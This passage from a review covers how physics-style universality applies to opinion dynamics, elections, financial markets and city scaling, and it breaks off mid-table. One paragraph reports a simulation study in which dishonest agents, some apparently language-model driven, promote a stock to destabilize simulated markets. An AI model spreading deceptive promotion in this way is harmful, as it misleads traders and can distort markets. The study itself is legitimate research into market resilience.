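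The measured value depends on how one fits the line. Ordinary regression assumes that only the relaxation times contain errors, not the correlation lengths, and gives 1.16 ± 0.12 for the same swarms. Cavagna and colleagues instead used a method that treats errors in both quantities alike. Ordinary regression does give too low a slope when the correlation lengths are also uncertain, as they argued, but their method gives too high a slope if most of the scatter is in the relaxation times. Two other fits, which used estimates of the actual errors, gave 1.32 ± 0.18 and 1.34 ± 0.18.

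The measurement clearly excludes the value for ordinary magnets and probably excludes the value for self-propulsion alone. It is only about one error bar from the value for inertia alone, so the case for including self-propulsion rests on a separate observation, that midges change neighbours about as fast as their velocities change.

The theory also makes the strong assumption that the swarm's density is constant, and it keeps only the first term of an expansion that is accurate close to four dimensions. In the theory, if turning midges lose even a little of their spin to the air, this loss is a relevant parameter, so its effect grows with the size of the swarm. Cavagna and colleagues argue that the swarms they filmed, of up to 780 insects, are too small for the loss to matter. In a large enough swarm, it should raise z from 1.35 to 1.73.

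## Opinion, voting and the formation of conventions

Physicists who model opinion have to guess the rule by which individuals change their opinions, because nobody can derive it from anything more basic. They then calculate what the rule implies for a whole population. If universality holds, an inaccurate rule could still give the right large-scale behaviour. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the models and a growing number of experiments that test such guesses on individuals.

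### Copying, majority rule and bounded confidence

In the *voter model*, an agent picked at random copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Suppose everyone can meet everyone and a share x of the population supports option A. The next update adds a supporter of A with probability x(1 − x) and removes one with the same probability, so the expected share never changes. The population must eventually reach consensus, where the share is either 0 or 1, so the chance that A wins equals x. Consensus takes a number of rounds proportional to the population size N, where a round is one update per agent on average. From an even split, it takes about 0.69N rounds, or 690 for 1,000 agents.

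A small change to the rule alters both results. In the *q-voter model*, an agent consults q others and switches only if they all hold the opposite opinion. With q = 2, A gains a supporter with probability (1 − x)x² and loses one with probability x(1 − x)², so the larger side tends to grow. Under *majority rule*, a random group of three adopts the opinion held by most of its members. Both probabilities are three times as large as for q = 2, so each side's chance of winning is the same under both rules.

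| Rule | Chance that an option with 52% support wins, N = 1,000 | Same, N = 10,000 | Rounds to consensus grow as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one agent | 52% | 52% | N |
| Switch if two others agree | 90% | Over 99.9% | ln N |
| Adopt the majority in a group of three | 90% | Over 99.9% | ln N |

The voter model is a borderline case. Its agents adopt A with probability (1 + m)/2, where m is the majority for A, so the majority force is exactly 1, the threshold value in m = tanh(bm). Sarkanych and colleagues connect it to majority rule with a formula in which an agent adopts A with probability ½[1 + tanh(km)/tanh k]. This gives the voter model as k approaches 0 and majority rule as k becomes very large, and any k above 0 favours the larger side.

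Rules for ties can matter even more. Serge Galam studied groups of four that keep the status quo when they split evenly. If a share x of people supports a reform, the share after one round of discussion is x⁴ + 4x³(1 − x), and the reform wins only if x starts above 77 per cent. Support that starts at 70 per cent falls to 65, 57, 42, 20 and 3 per cent in successive rounds.

On a lattice, the voter model also belongs to a different universality class from the Ising model. In an Ising system, an agent on the edge of a small patch usually has more neighbours outside the patch than inside, so the patch shrinks. Physicists call this *surface tension*. The voter model has no surface tension, and its patches break up as their boundaries grow rougher. Consensus among N agents takes about N² rounds on a line, N ln N on a square lattice and N in three dimensions. In an infinite three-dimensional population,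 both opinions survive forever. Starnini and colleagues note that surface tension appears if agents have inertia or if the rule makes copying less random, and either change takes the model out of the voter class.

On an uneven network, the result depends on the rule for choosing who copies whom. Suppose half the agents have 18 links and support A, while the other half have 2 links and support B. If a random agent copies a random neighbour, each agent's opinion counts in proportion to its number of links, and A wins with 90 per cent probability. If one instead picks a random link and lets either end copy the other, A wins with 50 per cent probability.

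*Bounded-confidence* models treat opinions as numbers, say between 0 and 1. In the version Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues published in 2000, when two agents meet, their opinions move closer together if they differ by less than a tolerance ε, and otherwise stay the same. The population settles into roughly 1/(2ε) groups, so a tolerance of 0.5 usually gives consensus and a tolerance of 0.2 gives two large camps. How far opinions move at each meeting mainly affects how long the population takes to settle.

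### The naming game and committed minorities

A convention, such as the name for a new object, can arise without anyone choosing it for the group. Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues modelled this in 2006 with the *naming game*, in which agents start with no names and meet in random pairs:

1. The speaker says one of the names it knows, chosen at random, or invents one if it knows none.
2. If the listener knows that name, both agents forget all others.
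3. If not, the listener adds the name to its list.

Early on, N agents introduce about N/2 names. If each agent remembers w of them, a listener knows the speaker's name with a probability of about 2w/N. When the listener knows it, the two agents together delete about 2w names; otherwise the listener adds one. Additions and deletions therefore balance when (2w/N) × 2w ≈ 1, or w ≈ √N/2. The population then remembers about N^(3/2)/2 names in total, and since each encounter adds at most one or two, reaching this peak takes on the order of N^(3/2) encounters. Simulations show that the number of encounters needed for consensus also grows as N^(3/2). For 10,000 agents, this is on the order of 100 encounters each.

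Consensus is faster if only two names exist. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, used this version to ask how many stubborn agents can overturn a convention. Everyone starts with name B except a committed share p, who always say A and never change. Let n_A, n_B and n_AB be the shares of uncommitted agents who know only A, only B, or both. In a large, fully mixed population they follow

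dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_A + (3/2)p n_AB,

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_B − p n_B.

The last term in each equation is the effect of the committed agents, who first teach A to agents that know only B and then make them forget B. For small p, there is a stable state in which most agents still use B. At p = 9.8 per cent this state disappears in a fold, as at the tipping points described earlier, so the change is abrupt. Just below the threshold, 65 per cent of the population know only B, and above it everyone adopts A. In a finite population, random fluctuations eventually lead all agents to adopt A even below the threshold, but the time this takes grows exponentially with N, whereas above the threshold it grows as ln N.

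The existence of a threshold is more robust than its value. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, added two continuous parameters to the rule and still found a threshold, with the same contrast between logarithmic and exponential times. But *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) reports that the threshold falls to about 7 per cent if only the listener updates. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) cites values from 10 to 40 per cent when agents differ in commitment. In one simulation in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), agents talked in groups with imperfect communication, and one committed agent converted a network of 327.

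Damon Centola and colleagues tested the idea on people in 2018, in an experiment described in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). They recruited 194 people for an online game and divided them into 10 groups, each of which first agreed on a name for a pictured face. They then added computer-controlled players who insisted on a different name and made up 15 to 35 per cent of a group. The new name took over in groups where this share was about 25 per cent or more.

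People probably needed a larger minority than the model predicted because they don't discard a familiar name after one successful use of another. To see how much memory can matter, suppose that each uncommitted agent uses whichever name it heard more often in its last M encounters. If s is the chance of hearing A in an encounter, and g(s) is the chance that A has a majority among M of them, a steady state requires s = p + (1 − p)g(s), where p is the committed fraction of the population. The old convention survives only while this equation has a solution at small s.

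| Encounters remembered, M | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed share needed | Any | 11% | 17% | 24% |

The threshold approaches 50 per cent for very long memories. A figure of 25 per cent is therefore plausible for people who remember about a dozen encounters, but it isn't fixed for all groups. It is also imprecise, because one more committed player in a group of about 20 raises the committed share by several percentage points. A group below the threshold might also have switched if the game had lasted longer.

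### Regularities in election results

Elections provide much larger samples. In 2007, Fortunato and Castellano, in *Scaling and universality in proportional elections*, studied open-list systems, in which people vote for a party and choose among its candidates. They divided each candidate's votes by the average for that party's list to remove the effect of the party's popularity. The results from three Italian elections between 1958 and 1987, one in Poland and one in Finland all fell on the same curve, a lognormal distribution in which the logarithm of the ratio has a variance of 1.08. Since the average ratio must be 1, the variance alone determines the curve. The median candidate gets 58 per cent of the list average, and about 2 per cent of candidates get more than five times the average.

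Fortunato and Castellano attributed the curve to word of mouth. In their model, each candidate persuades some acquaintances, who try to persuade theirs, until none of the party's voters are left to persuade. The model has three adjustable parameters and reproduces the curve well, but the curve has only one parameter, so the good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism. *On the Power-Law Tails of Vote Distributions in Proportional Elections* (2016) also argues that, for a given number of candidates and voters, the model violates the scaling it was meant to explain.

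Chatterjee, Mitrović and Fortunato (2012), in *Universality in voting behavior*, tested the curve itself on 15 countries. It also held in Denmark and in Estonia after 2002, but failed in five other countries with open lists:

| Country | Feature that might explain the failure |
|---|---|
| Slovenia | A candidate's election depends on votes in one small part of the district |
| Greece | Party leaders go to the top of the list automatically, and voting is compulsory |
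| Switzerland | Voters have several votes and can give a candidate two |
| Brazil | Districts are whole states, parties are weak, and voting is compulsory |
| Uruguay | Voters choose between lists, not individual candidates |

Chatterjee and colleagues found these explanations after seeing the failures, and nearly every country has some peculiarity that could be cited. Estonia provides better evidence. Until 2002 it used semi-open lists, which give the party more control over who is elected, and its results did not match the curve. They matched after the country adopted open lists. This suggests that voting rules help determine the distribution, somewhat as symmetry helps determine the universality class of a magnet.

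Researchers have also fitted the voter model to real voting. In *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?*, Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues (2013) simulated American counties using census data on where people live and work. Each agent copies someone from its home county or its workplace, with some random error. The researchers chose the size of this error to reproduce the observed standard deviation of county vote shares, 11 percentage points, so that match does not test the model. The model also reproduced the shape of the vote-share distribution and the way correlations between counties fall with the logarithm of distance, which they had not used to set the error.

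They then started the model from the 2000 results and predicted how far each county would deviate from the national average in 2004. For 80 per cent of counties, the ratio of predicted to actual deviation was between 0.6 and 1.5. The predictions probably succeeded partly because most counties changed little in four years. The model does not predict the national average, so it cannot predict who will win. *Voting Contagion* (2016) explains similar data from 1920 to 2012 differently, by letting the strength of peer influence vary between states and elections.

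A third regularity seems to need no influence at all. Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2024), in *Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections*, studied μ, the winner's margin divided by the number of votes cast. In their model, each of three candidates in a district receives a random weight between 0 and 1, and every voter chooses independently with probabilities proportional to the weights. For large districts this gives

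P(μ) = (1 − μ)(5 + 7μ) / [(1 + μ)²(1 + 2μ)²],

whatever the turnout. If one divides each margin by the average margin, this formula has no adjustable parameter. It implies, for example, that about 22 per cent of contests have a margin below a quarter of the average. Data from 32 countries follow the curve closely. In *Voter Turnouts Govern Key Electoral Statistics* (2025), Pal and colleagues use the same model to derive the distributions of votes for winners and runners-up.

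Two other countries, Belarus and Ethiopia, deviated strongly, which Pal and colleagues interpret as a sign of possible malpractice. Independent reports support their suspicion, but treating exceptions as fraud also makes the claim of universality harder to refute. The fit also reveals little about how voters decide. In a large district the random choices average out, so the margins depend only on how the candidates' popularity varies. The model assumes that variation rather than explaining it, and social influence could have produced it.

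### Does the micro-rule have to be realistic?

Many social scientists doubt that such simple rules describe people, and researchers have seldom measured the rules in individuals. Laboratory experiments have tried to measure how the chance of switching depends on the share y of others who disagree. If the chance is proportional to y^α, α = 1 gives the voter model. Starnini and colleagues report that the evidence conflicts. Social impact theory suggests that α is below 1, because each additional person adds less pressure, while studies of conformity suggest that it is above 1. One analysis found conformity but could hardly distinguish it from α = 1.

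This uncertainty matters because α = 1 separates two kinds of behaviour. In a large, fully mixed population, if α is 1.1, a small majority's lead doubles about every 7 rounds and the population reaches consensus. If α is 0.9, the lead halves about every 6 or 7 rounds and the population stays divided. The exponent is therefore a relevant parameter, but experiments have not established whether it is above or below 1. It may also differ between situations, since the studies that found values below 1 mostly involved people without strong prior opinions.

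Other experiments have tested particular rules. Solomon Asch found in the 1950s that a single dissenter greatly weakens a majority's influence, which supports the unanimity condition in the q-voter model. In a 2024 experiment by Fabian Dvorak and colleagues, people in groups of three made a choice, saw what the others had chosen, and chose again, almost exactly the situation the model describes. The evidence on bounded confidence is mixed. In one experiment, people's response to another opinion depended on differences in confidence rather than the distance between opinions, but in a study of views on redistribution, people converged more with peers who seemed close to them.

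A second difficulty is that different rules can fit the same election. In *Opinion models, data, and politics*, Gsänger, Hösel and colleagues (2024) fitted four models to results from the United States, Britain, France and Germany. For the American data the four curves were very similar, although a statistical comparison usually favoured a model in which people discount opposing views. They also proved that, for a fully mixed population, infinitely many rules give the same long-run distribution, because that distribution depends only on the ratio between the rate of moving from k supporters to k + 1 and the rate of moving back. Multiplying both rates by the same factor changes how fast opinion moves but not how often each result occurs. A set of election results therefore cannot identify the rule, though repeated measurements over time can eliminate some rules.

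Even the existence of influence is hard to establish. If voters in counties of 50,000 chose independently with equal probabilities, vote shares would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, compared with the observed 11. Copying can explain the difference. Suppose that agents in the voter model also copy a few fixed sources, such as newspapers, of which a favour one side and c the other. In a large population, the share x then has a long-run distribution proportional to x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(c−1), and ten sources on each side give a standard deviation of 11 points. But the same distribution arises without any influence if counties' leanings vary in this way, for instance because like-minded people live near one another.

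Such differences matter in the German data, where none of the four models could fit the Left Party's 2017 results because its support differed too much between the former East and West. As with synchronized oscillators, separating influence from a shared cause requires an intervention. A large experiment on Facebook, for example, found that users were slightly more likely to vote if they saw that their friends had voted. This shows that users influence each other, but it does not identify the rule that influence follows.

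Defenders of simple models reply that irrelevant details need not be realistic. Physicists have shown which details are irrelevant for fluids, but defenders of opinion models must vary the doubtful detail and show that the prediction survives. Fernández-Gracia and colleagues can do this for the logarithmic fall in correlations, which persists despite very uneven county populations and commuting patterns because it is typical of noisy diffusion in two dimensions. The defence also works for the existence of a threshold in the naming game, but not for its value. It also fails for the rule that settles ties in Galam's model and for an exponent α close to 1.

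Surveys could test these models on data not used to fit them. Starnini and colleagues describe a study of the European Social Survey, which asks people to place their views on a scale from 0 to 10. The distribution of answers changed less from year to year than it differed between countries or topics, even though other surveys show that individuals often change their answers. On political questions, the distribution often had five peaks: one in the middle, one at each extreme, and one between the middle and each extreme. This pattern matches neither consensus nor a split into two camps. Modellers have so far made little use of these data.

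## The shared statistics of financial markets

Financial markets produce far more data than surveys or elections, since a popular stock may trade thousands of times a day. The prices of shares, currencies and commodities also have several statistical regularities in common, which economists call *stylized facts*. Rama Cont listed them in 2001, and modellers still check simulated markets against his list, as in *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (2025). The three best known concern *returns*, the proportional changes in price over a fixed interval:

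- Successive returns are almost uncorrelated, except over intervals of a few minutes.
- The chance that a return exceeds x in size falls roughly as 1/x³ when x is large.
- *Volatility*, the typical size of returns, comes in clusters. The correlation between the sizes of two returns falls slowly with the time between them, roughly as that time to the power −0.2 to −0.4.

The direction of the next move is therefore nearly unpredictable, but its size can be partly predicted from the sizes of earlier moves. Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, report that for one-minute returns of 18 Tokyo stocks, the correlation between the sizes of two returns is 0.19 when they are one minute apart, 0.14 at five minutes and 0.11 at ten.

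The inverse cube means that doubling the size of a move makes it about eight times rarer. If a price moves by more than 3 per cent on one day in 100, it should move by more than 6 per cent on one day in 800, or about once in three years of trading. A normal distribution with the same number of moves above 3 per cent would produce a move above 6 per cent about once in 15,000 years. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 per cent. In this example, a move of that size would happen about once in 170 years under the inverse cube, but would be practically impossible under the normal distribution.

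### The square-root law of price impact

Buying a large amount of a stock pushes up its price. Investors therefore split a large order into many small ones, and the average price move from start to finish is roughly

I = cσ(Q/V)^δ,

where Q is the size of the whole order, V is the volume traded that day, σ is a measure of the day's volatility, and c is a constant. The exponent δ is close to ½. An order four times as large therefore moves the price only about twice as far.

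Earlier studies found values of δ between 0.4 and 0.7, often from the records of a single investment firm. Some theorists concluded that δ depends on the market, and others that it is exactly ½ everywhere. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested this using every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019:

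1. They used the exchange's server codes to work out which orders came from the same trader.
2. They treated consecutive purchases by one trader on one day as a single large order, and did the same for sales. They kept only orders that took more than a minute to complete.
3. For each stock with over 100,000 such orders, they averaged the price moves for each order size and fitted c and δ.
4. They repeated the analysis on simulated prices for which δ was exactly ½, to see how much the estimates would vary by chance.

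The exchange reassigned its server codes in 2015, so they counted each stock separately before and after the change, which gave 2,299 data sets. They also fitted δ for 1,293 active traders, counting a trader separately in each stock.

| | Average δ, real data | Spread (standard deviation) | Average δ, simulation | Spread, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.489 ± 0.0015 | 0.071 | 0.489 ± 0.0013 | 0.062 ± 0.001 |
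| Traders | 0.493 ± 0.005 | 0.177 | 0.521 ± 0.005 | 0.167 ± 0.007 |

For stocks, the method underestimates δ by 0.011 in the simulation, and correcting for this gives 0.500 ± 0.002. Most of the spread between stocks also appears in the simulation, so it is probably sampling error. The rest would correspond to true differences of about 0.035 between stocks. The same correction would lower the traders' average to 0.472, about four error bars below ½, so their result is less exact than it looks. Sato and Kanazawa acknowledge that their simulation is too simple to capture all the dynamics of price impact, which could explain discrepancies of this size.

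The survey also rules out two well-known theories, at least for Tokyo. Xavier Gabaix and colleagues derived δ from the sizes of large orders. If the chance of an order larger than Q falls as Q^(−β), their theory gives δ = β − 1. Doyne Farmer and colleagues derived a similar formula from the number of pieces traders split an order into. The exponents in both formulas are typically near 1.5, which gives the right average δ, but they vary between stocks. By the first formula, a stock with β = 1.7 should have δ = 0.7. Sato and Kanazawa found no correlation between δ and either exponent.

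The constant c varied between stocks, with an average of 0.84, as amplitudes vary between systems in the same universality class. Someone planning a large trade therefore still has to measure it for each stock.

The exponent also does not identify the mechanism, and *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) reports no consensus on what it is. One explanation assumes that the volume on offer grows in proportion to the distance from the current price. Moving the price by x then takes a volume Q proportional to x², so x grows as √Q. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) instead finds that each small order of size q moves the price by an amount proportional to √q, and that this effect fades as one over the square root of time. After n equal orders at regular intervals, the remaining effects add up to about 2√q × √n, which is proportional to √Q because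 the total volume Q is nq.

*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found the same exponent in anonymous trading records for Apple shares. Its tests with altered data suggest that the effect depends on the direction and order of trades.

### Simulated traders

The best-known agent-based explanation of the stylized facts is the model that Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi published in 1999. It has *fundamentalists*, who think they know what a stock is worth, and *chartists*, who follow trends and other traders. At each step:

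1. Fundamentalists buy if the price is below the stock's fundamental value and sell if it is above.
2. Optimistic chartists buy and pessimistic ones sell.
3. The price rises if there are more buyers than sellers, and falls if there are fewer.
4. Chartists switch between optimism and pessimism, influenced by the recent trend and by the majority among them.
5. Traders switch between the two strategies, usually towards the more profitable one.

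Fundamentalists dominate most of the time and keep the price near its fundamental value. Occasionally, chance and imitation produce a surge of chartists, and the price swings widely until fundamentalists dominate again. Changes in the fundamental value follow a normal distribution, so the fat tails come from the trading. *Econophysics of Stock and Foreign Currency Exchange Markets* gives a tail exponent of 2.64 for this model, fairly close to 3. But *Price Drops, Fluctuations, and Correlation in a Multi-Agent Model of Stock Markets* reports that in a rerun with 500 traders, the correlation of volatility decayed exponentially instead of as a power law.

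Cont and Bouchaud (2000) explained fat tails by herding alone. *Cont-Bouchaud percolation model including Tobin tax* describes their model on a lattice. Random links join traders into clusters, as in percolation. At each step, every cluster buys with probability a, sells with probability a, or does nothing, and the price changes in proportion to the difference between purchases and sales.

If a is very small, usually no more than one cluster trades at a time, so price changes have the same distribution as cluster sizes. On a random network at the percolation threshold, the chance of a cluster larger than s falls as s^(−3/2). Moves twice as large are then only 2.8 times rarer, instead of eight times. Letting the price move as the square root of net demand fixes this by doubling the exponent to 3. However, clusters decide afresh at each step, so turbulent periods do not persist. *Interdisciplinary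 Monte Carlo Simulations* notes that the model must be modified to produce volatility clustering. The model also needs a reason why real traders should be close to the threshold.

*Zero-intelligence* models leave out strategy altogether. Traders place and cancel orders at random, and the exchange matches them by price and time of arrival. In 2005 Farmer, Patelli and Zovko tested such a model on London stocks. Given the measured rates at which orders were placed and cancelled, the model explained 96 per cent of the variation across stocks in the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and 76 per cent of the variation in how fast prices wander. The exchange's matching rules seem to determine both quantities more than the traders' reasoning does.

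Purely random trading at constant rates does not produce long-lasting changes in volatility, but adding a small amount of trend-following can. In *KineticSim* (2026), a market of simple noise traders and momentum traders has both fat tails and volatility clustering.

### Why so many models fit

The models above may reproduce the same stylized facts because the micro-rules do not matter, as in a universality class, or because the stylized facts are too weak to tell models apart. The models do not share exponents as fluids and magnets do. Without adjustment, the tail exponent is 2.64 in one and 1.5 in another.

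An example without traders shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose that returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 per cent on nine days out of ten and 3 per cent on the tenth, and that the turbulent days come in runs. Successive returns are uncorrelated, because each is as likely to be up as down, but the sizes of returns on nearby days have a correlation of up to 0.26. Moves above 6 per cent are 7.5 times rarer than moves above 3 per cent, close to the factor of 8 expected from an inverse cube law. Changes in the flow of news could cause the turbulent runs even if traders never influenced one another. The example fails stricter tests, because moves above 12 per cent are about 700 times rarer than moves above 6 per cent, and the correlation of sizes decays exponentially if the runs begin and end at random.

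A stronger objection to the first reading is that universal behaviour should become clearer in larger systems, but some market models lose their realistic behaviour as the number of traders grows. Egenter, Lux and Stauffer found this in 1999, and *Econophysics* (2009) reports the same of Lux–Marchesi-type models, which remain in the fundamentalist state when the number of traders is very large. If 500 traders choose between two strategies independently, the share choosing each typically varies by about 2 percentage points. With 500,000 traders it varies by only 0.07 points, so a chance surge of chartists becomes extremely rare.

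*Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model* found a similar loss in a version of the minority game, in which traders gain by being on the less crowded side. The model produces market-like fluctuations only near a phase transition, and they vanish abruptly as the system grows. A finite Ising system likewise shows critical fluctuations only while it is smaller than the correlation length.

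Defenders can reply that the effective number of traders in a real market may be small. *Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I* (2008) proposes that traders become active when prices move a lot and inactive when prices are calm, which keeps the number of active traders in the range where the stylized facts appear. This could be right, but the result then depends on a rule about when people trade.

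The second reading therefore seems more plausible for the stylized facts. The square-root law is better evidence for universality, because its exponent has been measured precisely enough to rule out two theories and hardly varies between stocks.

### Markets of language-model traders

Markets of language-model traders offer a new test of whether the rules individual traders follow affect the shared statistics. In *TwinMarket*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 traders controlled by GPT-4o, who read news, posted on a forum and traded ten stock indices for five simulated months. They report fat tails and persistent volatility. They also ran a simulation with 1,000 traders, but mainly report how closely its prices followed the real market. They did not compare the stylized facts with those of a market of random traders, and five months of daily prices is very little data for measuring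 either fat tails or persistent volatility.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Utilities*, adapted TwinMarket and another design, StockAgent, to the same simulated exchange. They compared these with traders that follow fixed rules and with a hybrid in which a language model interprets the news for each type of investor and a formula chooses each trade.

| Market, first quarter of 2025 | Traders | Correlation between sizes of successive daily returns |
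|---|---|---|
| Language-model traders, TwinMarket design | 100 | −0.18 |
| Language-model traders, StockAgent design | 100 | −0.03 |
| Hybrid | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| Fixed rules | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| Real Chinese shares | | −0.08 |

Volatility clustering was thus strongest without a language model. Wang and colleagues count a positive value as a success, but the real market had no clustering in this period either. With only 57 trading days, the chance error in each correlation is about 0.13, so neither language-model market differs clearly from the real one. The populations also differed in size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the language model.

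Hashimoto and colleagues provide a better baseline. They simulated 500 days of trading by 1,000 rule-based agents, then replaced up to five of them with traders that used the language model Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether to buy or sell. These traders placed unusually large orders to increase their influence.

| | Excess kurtosis (zero for a normal distribution) | Correlation of sizes after 1 minute | After 5 minutes | Correlation of size with trading volume |
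|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Tokyo stocks | 7.85 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| No language-model traders | 5.11 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Five language-model traders | 5.87 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Simple agents had already produced the regularities, and adding language models barely changed them. Hashimoto and colleagues count every simulated value as a success because it is positive, although the correlation after five minutes is only a seventh of that in real markets. They may have found a new effect, in which returns tend to be lower after a price nears its all-time high, as in real markets. But the evidence is weak, because with five language-model traders the estimate for ten-day returns was −0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across five runs.

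Whether returns have fat tails may depend more on the rules of the market than on the traders. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) fitted a simple decision rule to trading choices by DeepSeek and GPT-4o. Both models followed trends and other traders, and tended to sell after gains. In a simulated market, these traders produced nearly normal returns when trades had a moderate effect on the price, but the same traders produced fat tails, with an excess kurtosis above 7, when Itkin increased that effect.

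Language models may trade more calmly than people. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a laboratory market where human traders often create bubbles. The models did not reliably produce large bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed fair value more closely as language models replaced random traders. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that language models' switching between trading styles only partly matches theories of human behaviour. In the Lux–Marchesi model, such switching causes the turbulence, so a market of language models might be less turbulent.

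Harmful agents can still destabilize such markets. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) added agents that promote a stock dishonestly to simulated markets of 100 to 2,000 traders. A market counted as collapsed if the harmful messages spread widely and it suffered a severe price distortion or shortage of buyers and sellers. The share of harmful agents needed for a 50 per cent chance of collapse fell from 4.7 per cent (about 5 agents) in the smallest market to 2.2 per cent (about 44 agents) in the largest. A threshold measured in a small market would therefore overestimate the share needed to destabilize a larger one. The same trend appeared with several other language models and with agents that followed fixed rules.

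## Scaling laws of cities and organizations

So far, population size has mattered mainly because small populations blur a transition. In research on cities, size is the main predictor. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues compared cities within the United States, China and Europe in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007). They found that many totals for a city follow

Y = Y0 N^a,

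where N is the city's population and Y0 is a constant for one country at one time.

| Quantity | Exponent a | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes, United States | 1.16 | +12% |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | +9% |
| Housing, United States | 1.00 | None |
| Length of electrical cables, Germany | 0.87 | −9% |
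| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | −11% |

Researchers often round these exponents to 1.15 for social and economic quantities and 0.85 for infrastructure. Output per person then varies as N^0.15, so doubling the population raises it by about 11 per cent. The same doubling lowers infrastructure per person by about 10 per cent.

Bettencourt and colleagues wrote that the exponents fall into "distinct universality classes", but "class" here means little more than whether a quantity grows faster or slower than population. Fluids and magnets in one universality class share the same exponents, whereas the urban exponents above 1 range from 1.07 for total electricity consumption in Germany to 1.34 for private research jobs in the United States, and the confidence intervals of these two do not overlap.

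They also used the exponent a to predict how a single city grows. In their growth equation, a city spends its resources on maintaining its residents and adding new ones. If a is below 1, growth eventually stops. If a is above 1 and resources exceed what maintenance requires, the population would become infinite in a finite time, so they argue that cities need ever more frequent innovations to avoid collapse. This assumes that a describes one city over time, although the data compare different cities.

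### Deriving 5/6 and 7/6

*The Origins of Scaling in Cities* (Bettencourt, 2013) derives the exponents from a model of people moving about and meeting. The model is a mean-field theory because it assumes that people are spread evenly through the city's public space. It also assumes that G, which measures how much a person gains from encounters at a given density of people, is the same in cities of every size, because human effort is limited.

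1. Everyone must be able to afford to reach anyone else. A newcomer's minimum income comes from encounters spread over the whole land area A, which gives GN/A. The cost of crossing the city is proportional to its width, √A. Setting the two equal gives A ∝ N^(2/3).
2. Roads and pipes grow bit by bit as people arrive, so each person adds a length equal to the typical distance between neighbours, √(A/N). The total area of the network is therefore R ∝ N√(A/N) = √(AN) ∝ N^(5/6).
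3. People actually meet on this network, where their density is N/R. Each gains GN/R, so total output is Y = GN²/R ∝ N^(7/6).

In American data for 2006, the exponent for roads was 0.849 ± 0.038, which agrees with 5/6 (0.833). The exponent for economic output was 1.126 ± 0.023, a range that excludes 7/6 (1.167).

Output grows faster than population in this theory because it depends on encounters and because the network grows more slowly than population. How much faster depends on the assumption about travel. If the cost of reaching everyone grows as A^(H/2), the output exponent is 1 + H/(4 + 2H), which is 1.10 for H = 0.5, 1.17 for H = 1 and 1.25 for H = 2. As H approaches 0, the advantage of large cities disappears. Bettencourt considers H = 1 the natural choice, but nobody has derived it from measurements of how people travel. The first step uses the newcomer's minimum income, and using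 average income, GN/R, instead would change the exponents to 3/4 and 5/4.

The theory predicts that the exponents for output and infrastructure add up to 2 whatever the value of H, because Y × R = GN². For American economic output and roads, the sum is 1.975 ± 0.044, which supports the theory. The theory gives all social and economic outputs the same exponent, so the sum for American patents and roads should also be 2, but it is about 2.12.

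Other theories start from different assumptions. Louf and Barthelemy (2014), in *How congestion shapes cities*, derive the scaling of road length, traffic delay, fuel use and land area from one parameter, a city's sensitivity to congestion. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) reports no consensus on the underlying process.

### Boundaries and scatter

The exponents depend on where one draws a city's boundary. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) made over 20,000 maps of the cities of England and Wales from 8,850 census wards. They joined neighbouring wards above a chosen population density, then added wards that sent more than a chosen share of their commuters to the resulting city. Total income, however, was roughly proportional to population whatever the thresholds.

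The exponent for patents varied considerably. It was above 1 for cities of over 10,000 people, but could not be distinguished from 1 for only those over 50,000. Places such as Cambridge produced far more patents for their size than the biggest cities, while some cities with over 180,000 people had none in ten years.

Supporters of urban scaling reply that the law describes an average and, according to *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013), requires cities to be defined consistently across scales. A boundary that separates commuters from their jobs would not test the theory fairly, because the theory is about people who can all meet. *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) describes work in which scaling in Europe became easier to identify when researchers harmonized city definitions and pooled cities from several countries. But this reply does not explain incomes in Britain, which scaled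 almost linearly with population even when city boundaries included commuters. Arcaute and colleagues suggest that London may affect the whole urban system.

Where a city's boundary is drawn also affects the scaling exponents for infrastructure. *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum* finds that exponents that are below 1 often move closer to 1 when American cities are extended to include their thinly populated fringes.

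The estimate also depends on how one models the scatter of cities around the trend. Most studies fit a straight line to the logarithms of Y and N, which assumes that the proportional scatter is the same for small and large cities. In *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016) fitted five models of the scatter to each of 15 data sets.

| Data | Lowest estimate of a | Highest estimate of a |
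|---|---|---|
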